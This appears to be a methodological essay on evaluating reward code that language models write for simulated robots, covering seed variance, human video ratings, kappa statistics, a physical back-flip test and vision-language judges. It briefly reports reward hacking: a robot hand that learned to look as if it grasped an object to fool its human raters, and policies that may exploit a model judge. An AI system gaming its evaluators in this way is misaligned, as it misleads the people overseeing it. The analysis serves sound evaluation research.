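The runs a study needs depend on the kind of claim being tested. A claim about one policy needs many rollouts, and a claim about one reward function needs many training seeds. A claim about a method for writing rewards also needs many reward samples, even if that leaves fewer seeds for each reward function.

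To see why, suppose a researcher can do 20 training runs, each with its own seed. With n reward functions and m runs of each, the variance of the overall average is σ²_f/n + σ²_t/(nm), where σ²_f is the variance due to the reward function and σ²_t is the variance due to training. The table gives the standard error of the average, in units of the total standard deviation, using the estimates from the crossed experiment.

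| Reward functions × runs of each | DoorKey-8×8 | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 × 2 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 5 × 4 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 1 × 20 | 0.98 | 0.35 |

Twenty runs of a single reward function say very little about the method on DoorKey-8×8. Using a new function for every run gives the most precise average, but makes it impossible to separate the two sources of chance. Ten functions with two runs each is a good compromise. A study could then proceed as follows:

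1. Draw ten reward functions from the same prompt, train each with two seeds, and count code that never runs as a failure. Wang and colleagues' best-of-three results for locomotion cover only five of ten seeds on HalfCheetah and four of ten on Hopper, because the other seeds had no valid reward function. Averages that leave out such cases make a method look more reliable than it is.
2. Use one set of seeds to choose the best function and a different set to score it. Choose checkpoints on separate rollouts in the same way.
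3. Give the expert reward as many training runs as the generated ones. If the aim is to find a good policy, keep the expert reward's best policy too.
4. Publish the score of every run. With 20 runs, readers can see whether the method usually works moderately well or sometimes fails completely.
5. Test each policy from varied starting states, and report successes for each policy separately. A pooled total such as "95 out of 100" could mean 20 policies that each fail occasionally or one policy in 20 that always fails.
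6. Save the reward code, seeds, settings and software versions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends keeping enough information to rerun every seed, while warning that runs on a graphics processor may not match exactly. Saving the reward code also allows other researchers to repeat the training after the language model has changed or disappeared.

For the leg-waving Ant, this would mean training 20 policies and watching five rollouts of each. That is 100 videos, the same number Xie and colleagues watched for each locomotion task.

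## How far people can judge unusual behaviour

The simulator records how fast the Hopper moves and how far its torso tilts, but it has no standard score for a back flip or for an Ant waving its leg. Xie and colleagues say they judged Text2Reward's locomotion tasks by watching videos, as earlier work had done, because they had no such scores or expert rewards. However, that earlier work used human judgement mainly to train the robots rather than to grade them.

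### Learning a back flip from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents without a hand-written reward. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent, each clip lasting one to two seconds, and picked the one closer to the goal. The person could also call the clips equally good or decline to compare them. A neural network learned from these choices to predict a reward for each step, and the agent trained on the predictions while the person kept comparing new clips.

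The network connects rewards to choices with the formula

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

P is the probability that the person prefers the first clip, and R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, P is 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers P to 71%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the person's choices as well as possible.

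For the Hopper's back flip, the researchers made 900 comparisons in under an hour, or about four seconds each. The robot learned to flip backward, land upright and do it again. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, puts the agent's total experience at about 70 hours, so the clips they compared covered about 1% of it.

There is good evidence that people can judge short clips of ordinary movement. On eight simulated robot tasks with known rewards, such as running forward, 700 comparisons were enough to train policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. Most of the people judging were contractors who had read a description of one or two sentences, and people's answers were usually only slightly less useful than answers calculated from the true reward. The back flip was not compared with a known reward in this way. The researchers supplied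 the feedback themselves and published videos of the result instead of a success rate.

OpenAI also describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to move into the camera's line of sight, where it looked as if it had grasped the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

The hand learned this trick because its reward came from people's choices, so training favoured whatever looked right from the camera's position. Text2Reward trained its locomotion policies with reward code, and people saw the policies only afterwards. This process doesn't reward a policy for misleading viewers unless the team uses people's comments to revise the code over several rounds. A side camera also shows nearly all of the Hopper's pose, because the robot stays in one plane, but the Ant's body can hide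 one of its legs.

### What the Text2Reward scores leave open

Xie and colleagues describe their rating procedure in one sentence, reporting that they watched the videos and agreed on which rollouts had succeeded. The paper omits several details that would help readers interpret the scores of 94% to 100%.

| What the paper does not report | What the omission could hide |
|---|---|
| Raters from outside the team | Leniency towards the team's own system |
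| Blinding, so that raters don't know which instruction or reward produced a clip | Seeing a back flip in an untidy tumble because the file is called "back flip" |
| Written criteria | A standard that changed from clip to clip, or that the raters chose after seeing the results |
| Agreement before discussion | Clips that divided the raters until one persuaded the other |
| A comparison reward | A task so easy that other reward functions would score as well |

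The task of making the Ant lie down shows why written criteria matter. The team counted 98 of 100 rollouts as successes, but in a separate demonstration a user rejected a policy trained on the same instruction because the Ant lay the wrong way up.

Even a report of how often the raters agreed would need care, because high scores make agreement easy. Suppose two raters each pass 95 of 100 clips. If they chose those clips at random, they would still agree on about 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

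κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agreed on 92 clips, kappa would be (0.92 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.16, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. To find out whether raters can recognise a failed back flip, researchers have to include failures among the clips, such as front flips and ordinary hops.

*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), a study of robots that follow spoken or written commands, used a more careful procedure. Two engineers sorted 908 successful runs into high, medium and low quality, using written criteria for each task. For example, when a robot had to move one object near another, a medium rating allowed at most one collision or one drop. The study reports a kappa of 85% for the engineers' agreement. The tasks were everyday ones such as picking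 up objects, and agreement on a back flip could be lower.

The missing comparison is the easiest to fix. The standard rewards would have served for moving forward, and OpenAI's post includes a hand-written reward for the Hopper's back flip:

R = b(1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05s)

Here b is the speed at which the torso rotates backward, h is the torso's height, s is the robot's backward speed, and p is the sum of each motor's action multiplied by the speed of its joint. Forward rotation makes b negative, so a robot that rocks back and forth loses on its forward swings most of the reward it gains on its backward swings. GPT-4's Back Flip function, by contrast, has no term for the body's rotation.

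OpenAI's researchers took two hours to write this function. They said it worked but produced a much less elegant flip than the one learned from comparisons. Other researchers later used it as a baseline in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019). Xie and colleagues could have trained a policy on it and mixed videos of its flips with their own. If both rewards had scored 100%, the score would reveal little about the quality of GPT-4's code. If raters had preferred one set of flips without knowing its source, that would have been real evidence about the reward.

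### Twenty votes on two running robots

Ma and colleagues avoided several of these problems when they tested whether human comments improve a Humanoid's running. They showed two videos, in random order, to 20 graduate and undergraduate students who had no part in the project and whose knowledge of reinforcement learning varied widely. One video showed a runner whose reward GPT-4 had revised in response to human comments, and the other showed the best runner from Eureka's automatic search. Fifteen students preferred the runner with the revised reward, and five preferred the other.

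If people had no preference overall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The 95% interval for the share of people who prefer the first runner is 51% to 91%, so the result favours that runner, but the size of the majority is very uncertain.

All 20 students judged the same pair of videos, so their votes are evidence only about those two clips. Testing whether human comments usually lead to a better gait would require several policies from each method, rather than more voters. For the same reason, 100 rollouts of one policy cannot replace training with new seeds.

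The vote also covers only one of the questions a user might have. The preferred runner did worse at the task given to the automatic search, which was to run as fast as possible. Its forward speed was 5.58, about a quarter slower than the other's 7.53. A person can reasonably prefer a slower robot with a steadier gait, but calling it more successful means judging it on a different task.

Ma and colleagues also describe the preferred gait as safer and more stable. It may be, but the students chose between two videos, which can't show how hard the feet hit the ground or how often the robot falls in other runs. A safety claim would need those measurements.

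Preference can differ from success even when people can see the score. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of clips, each shown with its total reward. In ambiguous pairs, most of them chose the clip with the lower reward, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. Researchers who want to know whether a robot did the task should therefore ask that directly and define success, since viewers who are asked which clip they prefer may judge something else.

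### Does judgement weaken as behaviour becomes stranger?

Human verdicts may deserve less trust the further the requested behaviour is from everyday experience. The argument for this has four premises, some stronger than others.

People may judge a movement by comparing it with others they have seen. Almost anyone can spot a limp in a walking humanoid. Most people lack a clear idea of how a one-legged robot with no arms should flip, so they may accept an awkward or incomplete flip. This explanation is plausible, but neither Christiano and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues tested it. Researchers could do so by asking the same people to rate familiar and unfamiliar movements whose correct ratings are already known.

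Names for unusual movements are also loose. "Trot" has an agreed definition, so two raters who know it can check the same thing, but "wave" has no set leg height or number of repetitions. With a "spider-like creep", one of the gaits that Sadikoglu and colleagues requested from an Ant, two raters could disagree completely while both using the words correctly. The premise is strongest for requests without an agreed definition, so it is weaker for a back flip, which is less vague than a creep.

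Video also hides forces and contacts, which limits what people can judge from it. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from their robot tasks because a person watching cannot see torque. The hidden force mattered most with the Assistax policy that pressed dangerously hard on a patient's arm. This limit applies to ordinary walking too, but acrobatic movements tend to involve harder landings, like those that broke a gear in Kang and colleagues' robot.

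The last premise is that people see only a few clips. This is true of many studies, but it results from their design, not from the strangeness of the behaviour. Longer clips do not necessarily solve the problem. In *RoboGaze* (2026), two annotators independently marked failures in each of 914 robot clips. Their agreement on whether a failure had occurred (kappa) was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for clips longer than 80 seconds. The Hopper's runs in Text2Reward lasted only 1.6 seconds, which makes agreement easier.

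Missing references and loose names therefore support the conclusion directly. Hidden forces and small samples would make a judgement of any movement less reliable, but they are a bigger problem when there is no standard measure to detect what viewers miss.

The main argument for relying on people's judgement is that they recognise many movements they cannot define. OpenAI calls the back flip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". *ICPL* (2024) gives some evidence for this from a humanoid robot learning to jump. A volunteer picked the most promising videos, and a language model rewrote the reward code in response. The volunteer passed over a "leg-lift jump" that a minimal measure of jumping would probably have selected, since it got the robot off the ground. The robot eventually learned to bend its legs and lower its body before jumping. Seventeen of 20 other volunteers preferred this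 result to one produced without feedback.

That supports human judgement, but people know what a human jump looks like because they have jumped. They may not be able to judge as well whether an Ant is creeping like a spider.

Readable reward code gives people a second way to check a behaviour. A viewer who sees a convincing back flip but finds no rotation term in the reward has a reason to measure the rotation. The neural network that Christiano and colleagues trained doesn't allow this check, because nobody can tell what it rewards by reading its weights. But code shows only what training rewarded, and the policy may have learned something else.

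### A physical measure for the back flip

For many unusual movements, a researcher can write a test based on the name before watching any videos. For example, a test for a Hopper back flip needs three conditions, which cover rotation, height and landing.

Rotation is the net number of backward turns between one upright pose and the next:

B = −(1/2π) Σ ωₜΔt

Here ωₜ is the torso's rotation speed at step t, positive when it tips forward, and Δt is the step length of 0.008 seconds. The robot is upright when its torso is within 0.2 radians of vertical and only its foot touches the floor. Because the robot starts and ends upright, B is always close to a whole number, and a single back flip requires B to be about 1.

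The height condition requires every part of the robot to stay above the floor whenever the torso is more than a quarter turn from upright. The landing condition requires the robot to touch down foot first and then hold an upright pose for 25 steps, or 0.2 seconds. These invented movements show what each condition rules out.

| Movement | B | Clear of the floor while tipped over | Upright landing | Back flip? |
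|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back flip | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Front flip | −1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hop with a rocking torso | 0 | Never tips over | Yes | No |
| Backward roll along the floor | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Turn in the air, landing on the torso | – | Yes | No | No |

The measure needs to count backward and forward rotation with opposite signs. Otherwise, six swings of 30 degrees back and 30 degrees forward would count as a full turn. Measuring only the torso is enough here because the Hopper's joints cannot turn all the way round, so a torso that completes a turn must take the leg with it.

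The test has to look at a whole run, because a single step doesn't show how many turns the robot has made. *Preference Transformer* (2023) shows that history can also matter in training. Its Hopper learned double back flips from 300 human comparisons, using a learned reward that took earlier movement into account. An agent whose reward depended only on the current moment failed to learn them.

People still have to choose the thresholds. A policy that flips again immediately after landing would fail the 25-step rule, though many people would accept its flips. Publishing the torso's angle and the contacts for each run would let readers apply their own limits. Judging a leg wave requires more decisions, such as how high the foot must rise, how many times, and how far the Ant may drift. Writing these down before watching the videos would at least stop the standard from changing to fit them.

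A measure can have loopholes of its own, as the flailing robots in HumanoidBench showed, so people should still watch some of the runs that pass.

### Models as judges

A language model could write the measure, as in LEARN-Opt, but Cardenoso and Caarls checked such measures only on tasks that already had an obvious one, such as forward speed. Other researchers use a *vision-language model*, which takes images as well as text, to judge the video directly. Several studies from 2026 compare these models' judgements with people's.

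*OSCAR* (2026) gave GPT-5 the instruction and 32 frames from each of 100 real robot clips. People had labelled half of the clips as successes and half as failures. GPT-5 agreed with them on 78 clips, a kappa of 0.56. It rejected 45 of the 50 failures but recognised only 33 of the 50 successes.

Errors of this kind can badly distort a success rate. If a policy succeeded in 95% of its runs, a judge with these error rates would mark only about 63% as successes (0.95 × 66% + 0.05 × 10%). A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them, but these rates come from ordinary manipulation tasks. To measure them for a back flip or a creep, somebody would first have to label a set of clips by hand, including failures.

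Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorM*, report the opposite bias. They studied generated videos of robots, in which an arm may stretch or a gripper may float free. They describe vision-language judges as too optimistic and weak at reasoning about three-dimensional space. One of their physical measures, which checks whether the robot's parts keep their length and move without sudden jerks, matched human labels 25.8% better, in relative terms, than the strongest vision-language model. The researchers set the measure's decision threshold using human labels, which may explain some of the advantage. A physics simulator already prevents arms from stretching, so the result applies only partly to simulated policies.

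A model can also agree with people about averages without being reliable on individual clips. In *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026), people rated quadruped videos from three versions of a video generator without knowing which version made each one. On all three scales, their average ratings ranked the versions in the same order as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But two random rankings of three versions match one time in six, and the versions may have differed enough for any sensible judge to rank them correctly.

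In another experiment, GPT-4o chose the best of 30 reward functions for the humanoid jump. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that only three of 20 volunteers preferred GPT-4o's choice to a policy developed with human feedback. The losing reward function had not been revised, so the vote does not isolate the quality of GPT-4o's judgement. The description and the vote match those in *ICPL* so closely that the two papers may report the same vote.

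The most relevant comparison is by Sadikoglu and colleagues, because it covers unusual gaits learned from generated reward code. They used a video-language model to score each policy out of 5 and a physical measure to score it as a percentage.

| Requested gait | Score | Eureka | Text2Reward | Language to Rewards | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | Model judge | 4.67 | 4.50 | 4.61 | 4.67 |
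| Trot | Physical measure | 79.6 | 78.1 | 9.8 | 86.8 |
| Canter | Model judge | 2.78 | 2.72 | 2.22 | 3.61 |
| Canter | Physical measure | 0.8 | 67.8 | 1.4 | 70.5 |
| Crab crawl | Model judge | 2.56 | 2.72 | 3.67 | 4.44 |
| Crab crawl | Physical measure | 1.8 | 65.2 | 32.3 | 47.7 |

For the canter, the judge rated Eureka and Text2Reward almost equally, although the feet followed the right pattern in most of Text2Reward's strides but almost none of Eureka's. The order of footfalls is probably hard to see in a video of a fast-moving robot.

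The disagreement over the trot may come from how the physical measure combines its scores. It multiplies four of them, for staying up, holding the commanded speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly, so a robot that scores 0.9 on three and 0.13 on the fourth gets only about 9%. Language to Rewards could therefore have produced a recognisable trot that scored low because its speed was wrong. Reporting the four scores separately would show whether this happened.

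People also compared the videos, and preferred ROOT's policies in 51% to 63% of pairs, where 50% would mean no preference. ROOT's lead with the model judge may be partly an artefact of its method, because it uses a video-language model to guide its search and picks its final policy from that model's descriptions. A policy selected using one such model may also do well when judged by another, much as the robot hand's policy came to satisfy the people watching it through the camera.
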